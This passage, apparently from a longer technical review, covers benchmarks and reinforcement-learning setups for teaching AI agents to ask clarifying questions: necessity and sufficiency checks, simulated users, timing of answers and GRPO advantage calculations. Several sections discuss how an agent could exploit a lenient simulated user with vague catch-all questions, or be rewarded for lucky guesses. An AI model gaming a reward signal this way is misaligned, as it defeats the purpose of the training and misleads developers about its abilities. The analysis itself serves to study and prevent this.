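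However, a task would also pass this check if it were impossible because of a faulty grading program, a wrong recorded answer, or another missing fact that nobody noticed. The sufficiency check guards against this by requiring at least one model to come close to a 90% pass rate when given every answer at the start. Scale Labs' website gives the figure as 85%.

| Without asking | With every answer | Likely explanation |
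|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The agents needed the withheld information |
| Pass | Pass | The agents got round the gap |
| Fail | Fail | The task is broken, too hard or missing something else |

The sufficiency check requires only one model to succeed, which is reasonable for a benchmark that compares strong models. It may be too lenient for training, because a model much weaker than the one that passed might ask every necessary question and still fail. Builders would do better to run the check on the model they intend to train.

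Neither test detects an edit that has created a different task. Agents asked to "count the pit stops" will count all of them and fail the original test, then pass once the builders supply the 25-second threshold. This is the pattern that the two tests are meant to find, so HiL-Bench depends on its human reviewers to notice that the edited request was already complete.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) uses a similar pair of checks for 210 questions that agents answer by searching the web. Each question describes an obscure person or thing using only features shared with a better-known one. Independent annotators first confirm that the question and the withheld details together fit only one answer. At least two annotators then reword each question and check that the same candidates still fit, to make sure the ambiguity doesn't come from the wording.

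To check that a question can't be answered without asking the user, the annotators look through the first five pages of Google results by hand, and three models try to answer it without a user. The question goes back for revision if at least two of the models get it right. This is looser than HiL-Bench's rule, because a question that only one of the three models can answer stays in. However, the famous lookalike makes a correct guess less likely even when there are only two or three candidates, since an agent that guesses will probably choose the lookalike.

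The results suggest that lucky guesses were rare. Even with search and a simulated user available, the best of 17 models answered only 13.7% of the questions. With the withheld details supplied, the best score was 71.5%. Most of the questions were therefore answerable, though by a smaller margin than HiL-Bench requires.

### Sorting tasks by repeated trials

*LHAW* has an explicit category for edits that create a different task. Its builders run an agent several times on each edited task and record how each trial ends. The grading program divides the task into separate checks, and the pattern of passes and failures on those checks is the trial's end state. If *c* is the number of successful trials and *k* the number of distinct end states, the classes are:

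| Class | Successes | Distinct end states | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | *c* = 0 | Any | The agent always fails without the information |
| Divergent | *c* > 0 | *k* > 1 | The agent succeeds only some of the time |
| Benign | *c* > 0 | *k* = 1 | The agent always succeeds, so it recovers the information |
| New task | *c* = 0 | *k* = 1 | The agent always reaches the same unsuccessful result |

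One edit in the benign class removed the position (new-graduate software engineer) from a request to write a job description. The agents still passed every check, so they must have recovered the position some other way.

The "outcome-critical" and "new task" classes overlap when *c* = 0 and *k* = 1. An invented office task shows why this matters. It asks for a list of all users aged 18 to 34, the age group for the spring campaign. The agent has to take the users from a particular file and save the list with the columns "Name" and "Email". The grader checks whether the spreadsheet exists, has the right columns and contains the right users. The table lists the results of these checks in that order, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

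| Edit | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | *c* | *k* | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source file not named | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | Benign |
| Column headings not given | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | Divergent |
| "Users in the campaign's age group" | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | Outcome-critical |
| "All users" | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | New task |

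The last two rows have identical numbers because the end state records only that the list of users was wrong. When the request mentioned the campaign's age group, the agents might have guessed the missing range differently each time, such as 18 to 25, 18 to 30 and 25 to 40. When the request was for all users, the agents produced the same full list three times, which was the correct response to that request.

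*LHAW* uses a language model judge to read the edited request and the agent's final response from each trial. The judge decides whether all the trials reached the same answer and whether that answer completes the edited request as written. Its instructions are to answer no if the agent relied on an assumption that the request doesn't state. So if all three agents had assumed an age range of 18 to 30, the edit should still count as outcome-critical.

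The office tasks come from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The trials there gave the following results for the three ways of removing information:

| Method | Candidates | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 233 | 146 (63%) | 54 (23%) | 15 (6%) | 18 (8%) |
| Vague wording | 229 | 173 (76%) | 39 (17%) | 5 (2%) | 12 (5%) |
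| Generic wording | 233 | 151 (65%) | 54 (23%) | 10 (4%) | 18 (8%) |

Roughly one in three deletions didn't make asking necessary, even though a model had selected facts to delete that seemed important and hard to guess. About one in thirteen deletions created a different task.

The 63% is probably too high, because some of the original tasks were too hard. Full success on TheAgentCompany was rare, so *LHAW* accepted office tasks on which the reference models passed at least half of the checks on average. On four of the 13 tasks it selected, no reference model fully succeeded. The agent will fail every trial of such a task whatever the builders delete, so the edit will usually count as outcome-critical.

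Results with the ask tool support the same conclusion. On *LHAW*'s published outcome-critical office tasks, the tool raised pass rates from 2–15% to only 15–20%, depending on the model. On the outcome-critical tool-use tasks, where the reference models had solved the complete versions, it raised them from 8–14% to 52–76%. A sufficiency check like HiL-Bench's would have excluded many of the office tasks.

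Of the 285 tasks in the published collection, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The builders kept all three kinds because they also wanted to see whether agents ask when they don't need to. Only the outcome-critical tasks are suitable for training that makes asking necessary.

Builders still need this sorting even if they remove more information from each task. On the tool-use tasks, the five models passed 87% to 100% of the complete versions. Without a user to ask, they passed 45% to 61% of the tasks with one missing segment and 35% to 44% of those with two. Removing a second segment made guessing harder, but each model still passed more than a third of the tasks without asking. These figures include the benign and divergent tasks, so they describe the published mixture rather than deletions in general.

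### Checking that two answers remain plausible

Stoisser and colleagues want to know whether an edited prediction task really has more than one reasonable reading. A language model and then a human reviewer apply the same four-item checklist:

- **Plausible alternatives:** at least two reasonable readings fit the edited task.
- **Ambiguity preservation:** they still fit when one considers the instructions and the data together.
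- **Decision relevance:** choosing between them changes something that a competent solver would do, such as which column to predict.
- **Task preservation:** the edit has removed only the information needed to create the ambiguity.

The requirement for plausible alternatives would exclude "count the pit stops", which has only one sensible reading. The ambiguity preservation item checks for leaks, and the model has to quote any it finds. In the bicycle task, the phrase "rentals per hour" would reveal the target even if the word "count" were removed. In the cactus task, "predict a probability" would reveal much of the scoring rule. Some competitions failed the review because the submission format made the rule obvious. Others failed because the alternative rules would not have changed what a solver should do.

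Language models were not reliable enough to do this review alone. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the final human decision to keep or reject a task in 85%, 80% and 81% of cases, respectively. The reviewers kept 112 of the 149 competitions, so if the comparison covered all 149, a model that approved everything would have agreed 75% of the time.

For the 51 tasks with a hidden target column, Stoisser and colleagues also tested whether any of six methods could pick out the real column from the data. A random choice would be right half the time.

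| Method of choosing the column | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the distributions of values | 59% | 45–71% |
| Compare how well a standard statistical model predicts each column | 49% | 36–62% |
| The same, with a stronger statistical model | 51% | 38–64% |
| Ask Claude Opus 4.7, with the original task description | 63% | 49–75% |
| Ask Claude Opus 4.7, with only the data and column names | 55% | 41–68% |
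| Ask Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to use their knowledge of the subject | 57% | 43–70% |

Every interval includes 50%, so none of the methods clearly beat chance. But with only 51 tasks, a modest leak could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the distributions scored 59%, even though they are identical by design and contain no clue. The best method, at 63%, got 32 tasks right, one more than an agent would get by always choosing val_1. Its interval extends to 75%, so the test can't rule out a fairly useful clue.

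Even a perfect result here would not make asking necessary in HiL-Bench's sense, because a guess between two equally plausible columns is right half the time. When the agents in the study had nobody to ask, they predicted the original target in 26% to 55% of runs and, on the tasks with a hidden scoring rule, pursued the original objective in 38% to 75% of runs, all far above 5%. The hidden-rule rates are presumably this high because many of those rules are close to what a data scientist would choose by default.

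A wrong guess can also earn part of the reward, because these competitions have graded scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.692 on the bicycle task when it added the two columns together, compared with 0.937 on the complete version. Other mistakes lowered the score more, and runs that predicted the wrong target averaged between 0.13 and 0.17. A builder who wanted to train on these tasks could put five independent choices of this kind into one task and require all five to be right, which would reduce the chance of passing by guessing to about 3%.

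### A different model may not need to ask

A necessity check shows only that particular models failed without asking. *LHAW* provides direct evidence that this matters. Without a user, the models passed these shares of its 31 outcome-critical software tasks:

| Model | Without asking | With the ask tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 35% |
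| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 48% |

GPT-5.2 also passed every divergent and every benign software task, as one would expect if its own trials had determined the classes. The missing information was therefore decisive for GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved nearly half of the same tasks without it and gained almost nothing from the ask tool. Many of these tasks would reward Claude for not asking if it were trained on them.

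The same thing could happen to HiL-Bench if newer models know more conventions or search codebases more thoroughly. Scale Labs' leaderboard reports only runs with the ask tool, so its scores don't show how many tasks the leading models could now pass without it. Rerunning the current models without the tool would show this.

The check also depends on what else the agent can use. HiL-Bench compresses the history of each codebase, but the codebases are public, so an agent with internet access might still find the original text online. Deng and colleagues had to search Google by hand for this reason.

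Training can make a question unnecessary. Suppose a model attempts the pit-stop task many times, learns from the simulated user that the threshold is 25 seconds, and receives a reward whenever its query contains that figure. It may eventually write 25 without asking. A task that passed the check before training might later fail it, so builders should repeat the check during training or avoid using the same task too often.

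### What three trials can show

A small number of trials can easily miss a lucky guess. If an agent guesses a missing fact correctly one time in five, the chance that it fails three times in a row is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

About half of such tasks would therefore look outcome-critical after three trials. An agent that guessed correctly 63% of the time would still fail all three trials once in twenty. The benign class has the same uncertainty, because a task that the agent solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of producing three successes.

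If a guess is right one time in five, builders need 14 trials to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If it is right one time in twenty, they need 59. Running that many trials on every candidate task would be expensive if each one takes an agent an hour, but builders could start with three and continue only with the tasks that no trial has solved by guessing. They can also combine trials from several models, but one model's failures are weak evidence about how often another model will guess correctly.

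Putting several gaps into one task helps more, because three independent guesses, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, all succeed less than 1% of the time. With a single gap, a three-trial check is weak, which becomes obvious once training starts. The chance of at least one correct guess in a group of eight rollouts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and an outcome reward would reinforce that guess.

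## How does the withheld information reach the agent?

Task builders decide who acts as the user, what that user knows and volunteers, how precise a question must be to get an answer, and when and how many questions the user will answer. These choices affect how many rollouts succeed. They also determine which questions get a useful answer, and therefore what kind of question the agent learns to ask.

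Four published designs make these choices differently, but all use a language model as the user. The two training runs by M R and colleagues alone took about 150,000 conversations with simulated users.

| Design | What the user has | Reply to other questions | Number of questions | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | A record of each gap and its answer | "irrelevant question" | No fixed number | Any time |
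| *LHAW* | The original instructions and a list of what is missing | Use your best judgment, or "I'm not sure" | No fixed number | Any time |
| M R and colleagues | The full description of the picture | No preference | In training, one per hidden detail or fewer | Before the assistant writes its description |
| Ambig-DS | The hidden target column or scoring rule | A fixed refusal | One, under 50 words | After a look at the data, before any modelling |

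### What the user knows and volunteers

In HiL-Bench, by Elfeki and colleagues, the agent gets missing information through an ask tool that simulates the user. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the agent's question with the annotators' record of each gap and its sample questions. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The model never writes the reply, so it can't invent a fact or reveal an extra one. Its weights are public and fixed, so other researchers can repeat the test later with the same simulated user.

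However, this user can't discuss anything the annotators didn't record. An agent that asks about a real problem the annotators overlooked gets the same "irrelevant question" reply as an agent that asks something pointless.

In *LHAW*, a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, plays the user and writes its own replies. It sees the original instructions, the edited instructions and the removed segments. Its policy is to answer only questions about the removed segments and to tell the agent to use its best judgment on everything else, but the prompts printed in *LHAW* differ somewhat from this description. The general prompt instructs the model to compare the two versions, find what is missing and supply the exact values. The tool-use tasks have a stricter prompt, written to make the conversation more natural and to keep the user from making things up. Under that prompt, the user may state only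 what the original instructions contain, and says it isn't sure or can't remember when the agent asks about anything else.

If the user replies "Use your best judgment", the agent can decide for itself, and it also learns that the point it asked about is not one of the missing details. A careful agent might instead search for the fact after "I can't remember", since that reply doesn't give it permission to decide.

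M R and colleagues tell their user, which has the full description of the picture, to volunteer nothing, give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. If the assistant asks about something the description doesn't mention, such as the colour of the birds near the road sign, the user states no preference.

To check whether the user kept to these rules, the researchers had a model audit 667 of the user's answers to each of their two trained assistants. The user had volunteered only 1% of the hidden details in its answers to one assistant and 3% in its answers to the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both played the user and did the audit, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

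In Ambig-DS, by Stoisser and colleagues, the user has an even narrower job. It answers the literal question and reveals the target column only if the agent explicitly asks for it. On the tasks with a hidden scoring rule, it can give the name of the rule, whether higher scores are better, and what kind of values to submit, but no modelling advice. Because the user has so little freedom, it matters less which model plays it. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude in that role, one agent's benefit from asking fell from 0.20 to 0.18 on the target-column tasks and didn't change on the others.

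### How precise a question must be

Suppose the person in the pit-stop example asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in "recent seasons", without explaining that "quick" means shorter than 25 seconds and "recent" means from 2015 onwards. The replies below are invented, but they follow the rules of the two designs.

| The agent asks | HiL-Bench | *LHAW*, general prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Can you tell me more about what you need? | irrelevant question | I meant stops under 25 seconds, from 2015 onwards. |
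| Below how many seconds is a pit stop quick? | A quick pit stop is shorter than 25 seconds. | Below 25 seconds. |
| How short is quick, and which seasons are recent? | A quick pit stop is shorter than 25 seconds. | Under 25 seconds, and from 2015 onwards. |
| Should I put the count in a table? | irrelevant question | Use your best judgment. |

The vague question fails in HiL-Bench because it doesn't single out one gap. A question that partly overlaps with a gap, such as "What do you mean by quick?", should succeed, because questions are accepted if a helpful person would naturally give the missing fact in reply. When a question covers two gaps, the model matches it to the gap the question targets most directly, and the agent has to ask again about the other.

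In *LHAW*, a vague question probably works as well as a precise one, because the prompt tells the user to look for whatever is missing. The stricter prompt for the tool-use tasks discourages extra information, but if a question asks two things, it still lets the user answer both where it can.

A strict matching rule also produces errors. Elfeki and colleagues compared their model's decisions with human labels and found that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and that it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. If it accepted fewer than 80% on any one task, they added sample questions until the figure passed 85%. They consider the rejection of a valid question the more damaging mistake, yet 91% is the weaker of the two figures. An agent that asked one good question about each of four gaps would have all four accepted only about 69% of the time:

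$$0.91^4 \approx 0.69$$

The agent could rephrase the question, but it can't tell from the reply "irrelevant question" whether its wording was wrong or nothing was missing from the task. Some agents will conclude that the decision is up to them.

Results from *LHAW* show that agents can benefit from asking badly formed questions if the user is tolerant. Among trials in which the agent asked something, a language model judge found badly formed questions in 45% of those with Gemini 3 Flash and 97% of those with GPT-5.2, most often because the agent had bundled several questions together. Even so, the ask tool raised GPT-5.2's pass rate on the tool-use tasks by 32 percentage points, which tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the largest gain of the five models. In HiL-Bench, the agent would have received an answer to only one part of each bundle.

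### How many questions the user will answer

Ambig-DS has the strictest limit, allowing the agent only one question. The agent writes a self-contained question of fewer than 50 words, or the word NONE, then waits for the reply. On tasks with a hidden target column, this recovered 60% to 89% of the score that each of the five agents had lost to the missing information. On tasks with a hidden scoring rule, it recovered 75% to 100%.

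One question can help this much because each task has only one gap. It would not be enough on a HiL-Bench task, where three to five gaps each need their own question. Some agents also wasted their question. GPT-5.4 predicted the original target in 27% of runs without a user and in 71% when it could ask, but it still predicted the decoy in 24% of the runs where it could ask. Stoisser and colleagues point out that their design may understate the benefit of asking, because a longer conversation might recover more, or overstate it, because real people are less reliable than a user who is always available and truthful.

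In training, M R and colleagues allow at most one question per hidden detail, without telling the assistant the number, and an impatient user may stop sooner. The program draws the number of questions that this user will answer, *p*, from this distribution:

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 1.5$$

*B* is the budget, the largest number of questions the assistant could ask, and *b* is any whole number from 1 to *B*. The formula gives the chance that the user answers *b* questions or fewer. If α were 1, the user would be equally likely to stop after any question. A value of 1.5 makes later stopping points more likely than early ones. With a budget of ten questions, the chances are:

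| *b* | Calculation | User answers *b* questions or fewer | User answers question number *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1^1.5 | 3% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.3^1.5 | 16% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.5^1.5 | 35% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.7^1.5 | 59% | 54% |
| 9 | 0.9^1.5 | 85% | 28% |
| 10 | 1^1.5 | 100% | 15% |

The last column is 1 minus the chance that the user has already stopped. This user always answers the first question, has about an even chance of answering the seventh, and answers 6.5 questions on average.

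The program draws *p* once for each group of 32 rollouts on the same picture. Otherwise, one rollout might score above the group's average only because its user was more patient, and training would reinforce questions that were no better than the others.

The researchers expected an assistant trained with impatient users to learn to ask its most valuable questions first, but the results did not clearly show this. When they tested both assistants with impatient users on 78 new pictures, the one trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. When the assistants could also decide when to stop asking, they recovered 57.7% and 61.9%, respectively.

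Two features of the setup may explain this. The reward counted every hidden detail equally, so the assistant gained nothing by asking about the horse and buggy before the tree. The user's patience also did not depend on the questions, so a dull question was no more likely to end the conversation than a good one. Real people may behave differently. M R and colleagues suggest that people keep answering while they still have something important to say.

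Telling the agent how busy the user is had a larger effect in *LHAW*, which added a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and left the user's answers unchanged. Across 300 runs on tool-use tasks, the agent asked 266 questions when the note described a supervisor who was waiting to help, and 124 when it described an executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. Compared with having no user, the agent's score on the grader's checks rose by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive, so it got about two-thirds of the gain with fewer than half as many questions.

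### Gaps that appear only during the work

A user can help only with a gap that the agent has noticed, and many gaps can't be seen from the request alone. One HiL-Bench task asks about "overcrowded" schools, and the agent has to check the tables and documentation to find that neither defines the word. Another needs an overall rating from a database with seven similarly named rating columns.

Gaps like these largely explain why Claude Opus 4.6 found only 11% of the gaps when Elfeki and colleagues gave it the requests without the databases, compared with 61% when it also had the databases (63% in another version of the paper). Most of the difference came from missing values and ambiguous terms. Detection of contradictions fell least, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

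The answering rule may explain part of this drop. An agent that hasn't seen the seven columns can't ask which of them to use, and a broader question about ratings might be judged irrelevant. So the 11% probably understates how often the model detected that something might be missing.

The picture tasks of M R and colleagues can't teach this kind of discovery, since the assistant sees only the request. HiL-Bench and *LHAW* keep the ask tool available throughout the task, so the agent can start working, notice a problem and then ask. In Ambig-DS, the agent can explore the data but can't fit any models before it writes its question.

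### How late an answer can arrive

Exploring takes time, and an agent that asks late may already have built the wrong thing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study from May 2026, measured the effect of this delay. Its researchers turned off the ask tool and had the user volunteer the withheld information at a chosen moment, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

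The experiment used 84 underspecified tasks from *LHAW*: 36 tool-use tasks, 30 office tasks and 18 software tasks. Each model first did the complete version of a task to establish how many actions it took. The message with the missing information then arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through that number of actions. If the model had taken ten actions, for example, the message arrived after action 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. In two other conditions, the model had complete instructions from the start or never received the message, which makes seven conditions. Each model tried each task three times in every condition. Four models did the tool-use tasks and three of them did the rest, for a total of 6,048 runs.

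The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded, with the number of task-model pairs in brackets.

| Missing information | Complete | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal (18) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use, input (28) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Software, goal (21) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
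| Software, constraint (31) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Software, input (24) | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

The first row has the clearest result. When a tool-use task lacked its goal, an answer 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as complete instructions, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. In one of these tasks, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, but the agents produced JSON by default. When the answer came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions to switch formats. By 90%, all three had finished the file in the wrong format.

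Missing inputs, such as which table holds the customer records, caused a more gradual decline. An agent without this information explores the database, and some of what it learns is still useful once it gets the answer.

In the software tasks of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, even an answer at the 90% point raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points over no answer. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that any answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. The only sizeable fall below "never" in the table is for tool-use inputs at 90%, and it amounts to about two of the 28 combinations. Late answers may do less harm in software because an agent can still edit code it has already written. Some software tasks took only one action with complete instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which would make timing seem less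 important than it is.

The table leaves out the tasks that reveal little about timing. The models solved at most 29% of the office tasks even with complete instructions, and only 12% of the tool-use tasks that were missing a constraint. There were also very few tasks with missing context.

The study also measured wasted work, defined as actions before the message that the same model didn't take when it had complete instructions. On office tasks, the wasted share of actions before the message rose from zero when the message came at 10% to 22% when it came at 90%. On software tasks, the number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits because they include useful exploration.

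In a further 300 sessions on office tasks, the researchers let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, so asking earlier and more often didn't bring more success here. But the two models differ in many other ways, and both completion rates are very low.

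Together with the HiL-Bench test, these results suggest that an agent should look around first and ask before building anything. Reading tables and files takes little effort and reveals most of the gaps, whereas a late answer does harm because the agent has already produced output on a wrong assumption. The rules of Ambig-DS require this order. In the other designs, an agent would have to learn it, and an outcome reward might give it little reason to do so on the software tasks, because late answers there still led to success most of the time.

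### How the answering rule shapes the questions

Under HiL-Bench's rule, a request such as "Please clarify the requirements" earns nothing. Training should therefore teach an agent to identify exactly what it is unsure of and to ask about one thing at a time. That is useful, but the agent may also learn to send four separate messages when a colleague would prefer one with four questions.

Training with the general prompt in *LHAW* would reward an agent for asking without reading the task. If "What have I missed?" returns every removed segment, the agent can send that question at the start of every task. This is a prediction, because *LHAW*'s tasks have so far been used only for testing.

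M R and colleagues provide some direct evidence, with a user that falls between these two. The user was instructed to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to the assistant trained with patient users contained two or more hidden details, and the average was 1.06. For 81% of the details the user revealed, the assistant had named only the topic, such as the background, and not the particular property. The user was also supposed to deflect open-ended questions, but it deflected only 5% of this assistant's questions.

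The assistant's questions became broader during training. The untrained model asked questions like "What color are the lanterns?", while the trained one asked what to include in the background or the foreground. In tests with simulated users, the trained assistants' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer on average. Broader questions made sense because the number of questions was limited and one answer could cover several details. For example, asking what is behind the road sign can reveal the tree as well as the blue sky, which a question about the sky's color would not.

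M R and colleagues conclude from the audit that their assistants mostly got the hidden details by asking for them, and the low rate of volunteered details supports this. But the assistants had also found that one broad question could draw out two details. This does little harm when the task is a picture, since "What should be in the background?" is a reasonable question. In the pit-stop task, a question like "What should I know about these stops?" would leave the user to find the gap, which the agent was supposed to learn to do itself.

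None of the four designs varies the user's strictness during training. Builders could vary it so that neither habit always works, but they would need to keep it constant within each group of rollouts, as M R and colleagues did with patience. Otherwise, training would reinforce whichever questions happened to go to a generous user.

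## Can reward for the finished task alone teach an agent to ask?

Reward for the finished task alone can teach an agent to ask if asking is nearly the only way to succeed and the model already asks sometimes. In the published experiments, though, such reward has taught models what to ask much more reliably than whether to ask.

The argument for an outcome reward is that, on a task that has passed its necessity check, rollouts that contain the right question score higher, so training makes the question more likely. Nobody has to define or score good questions, which is attractive because a model can learn to exploit any such definition.

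### Eight attempts at one task

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, calculate as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s + \delta}$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of rollout *i*, *R̄* is the group's average reward, *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *δ* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The trainer makes everything the model wrote in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. M R and colleagues leave out the division, so their advantage is simply the reward minus the average. The table uses this simpler advantage for four possible groups of eight rollouts on the pit-stop task, where a correct count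 earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| What the eight rollouts do | Average reward | Advantage of asking | Advantage of a lucky guess | Advantage of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ask and succeed, 6 guess wrong | 0.25 | +0.75 | – | −0.25 |
| All 8 guess wrong | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 ask and succeed, 3 guess right, 3 guess wrong | 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |
| The same, but a question costs 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

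Builders hope for the first group. In the second, every rollout does equally badly, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, however valuable a question would have been. This can easily happen with a model that rarely asks. If it asks in 2% of its rollouts, a group of eight contains no question 85% of the time, and even a group of 32 contains none 52% of the time.

In the third group, the trainer can't distinguish a lucky guess from an informed answer, so it reinforces both equally. Asking still becomes more likely on average, because half of the guesses fail. The six guesses have an average advantage of −0.125, which is 0.5 below that of asking. In the first group, this difference is 1. The difference in advantage always equals the difference in average reward between asking and guessing, so agents still learn to ask on tasks they can often guess, but more slowly. Once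 there is a penalty for asking, however, each lucky guess is reinforced more than a question is.

Dividing by the standard deviation can greatly magnify such a penalty. Suppose the request was complete and all eight rollouts succeed, but four of them ask a needless question and lose 0.1 for it. The rewards are 0.9 and 1, so the advantages before division are only −0.05 and +0.05. The standard deviation is also 0.05, so dividing by it gives −1 and +1, the same values as in a group where half of the rollouts fail outright. This helps if the model can tell complete requests from incomplete ones. If it can't, it may learn to ask less often about both.

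When a task has several gaps, it is more likely that every rollout in a group will fail. Suppose a task has three gaps, only a fully correct result counts, and the model has a 20% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others. It asks about all three in 0.8% of its rollouts, so only about 6% of groups of eight contain such a rollout. In the other groups, a rollout that asked two good questions scores the same as one that asked none. Builders can avoid this by giving partial credit for a partly correct result.

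### Two methods from 2024

Researchers were selecting questions by their results before they used GRPO for this purpose. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to ask about a person's circumstances before giving everyday advice. A second model played the person, using an invented biography such as that of a bistro owner in Brooklyn. GPT-4, which could see the biography, wrote an ideal answer to each request.

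The model being trained then held ten conversations with the simulated person about each request. For each request, the researchers kept the conversation that most increased the probability of the ideal answer, as measured by the original model. They trained the model to imitate these conversations, then repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's advice to the original model's in 72% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement.

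Training only the questions isn't enough. When Andukuri and colleagues tried this, the model lost its ability to answer. When they added GPT-4's ideal answers, the model began to invent facts about the person, because those answers used details that the conversation had never revealed. Training succeeded when they added the model's own answers instead. GRPO avoids this problem in a similar way, since it reinforces the model's own final answer together with the questions that led to it.

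In STaR-GATE, the program set the length of each conversation, so the model didn't learn when a question was unnecessary. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) studied when a model should ask. They suspected that ordinary training discourages questions because people who compare two replies don't see how the conversation would continue. A confident answer looks more complete than a question, even when it is based on the wrong interpretation.

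They therefore simulated what would happen next. Suppose half of the people who ask about "football" mean soccer and the other half mean the American game. An answer about soccer satisfies half of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean can lead to the right answer for everyone and score 1, so the question becomes the preferred reply in the training data. If the request has only one meaning, a direct answer and a question can both score 1, and the researchers broke ties in favor of the direct answer.

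Compared with ordinary preference training, this raised a combined measure of how many answers were correct and how many of the expected answers the model found by about 5%. The models' decisions about when to ask became 3% more accurate. The gains were modest, but Zhang and colleagues gave the model reasons both to ask and not to ask. Later researchers extended the idea to longer conversations. CollabLLM (2025), for example, combined rewards for task performance, efficiency and engagement.

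### Learning what to ask

The clearest evidence for outcome reward comes from a picture-description task by M R and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 290 pictures and tested it on 78 others. In each training step, the model held 32 conversations about each of eight pictures. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its finished description, so an answer from the user raised the reward only if the model used it there.

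This reward gives partial credit. Suppose a picture has eight hidden details and the 32 rollouts recover half of them on average. A rollout that recovers six has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, and one that recovers three has an advantage of 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125. The model can learn from this group even if no description is complete.

The table shows the share of hidden details that the untrained model and the two trained versions recovered with patient users, and the share they recovered without asking anything.

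| Test | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |

All three models asked the same number of questions in the first test, so the gain of about 50 percentage points came from better questions and better use of the answers. In the second test, without questions, the model trained with patient users scored 1.2 points lower than the untrained model, a difference well within chance. Its gain in the first test therefore didn't come from just learning what pictures usually contain. The model trained with impatient users did get slightly better at guessing, by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.5).

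Asking added about 13 points for the untrained model and about 65 for the one trained with patient users. Training compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, which helps explain why it improved the questions much more than the guesses. If every rollout guesses that the sky is blue, the guess raises every reward and the average by the same amount, so the advantages don't change, but they do change when only a few rollouts ask a question.

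Each version was trained only once, so the small difference between the two may be due to chance, but an improvement of 50 points is too large to explain that way. Just 290 tasks were enough, although the model practised on each one many times.

### Learning whether to ask

In this training, the program fixed the number of questions, so every rollout in a group contained the same number and the agent never decided whether to ask. This prevented groups in which nobody asks, but it also meant no rollout could earn a higher reward by asking when the others hadn't, or by stopping at a better moment.

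M R and colleagues later let the models choose before each question whether to ask another, up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. The untrained model rarely asked anything, while the trained models asked in most conversations. Some of what they had learned therefore carried over to deciding whether to ask, which training had not rewarded.

However, the models stopped asking too soon. With a patient user, asking one question per hidden detail would have taken about 8.6 questions per picture. The model trained with patient users asked about 6.7, and the one trained with impatient users asked about 3.8. Across both models and both kinds of user, recovery was 7 to 13 points lower than in the tests that fixed the number of questions. These differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, which suggests that the models missed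 details mainly because they asked too few questions.

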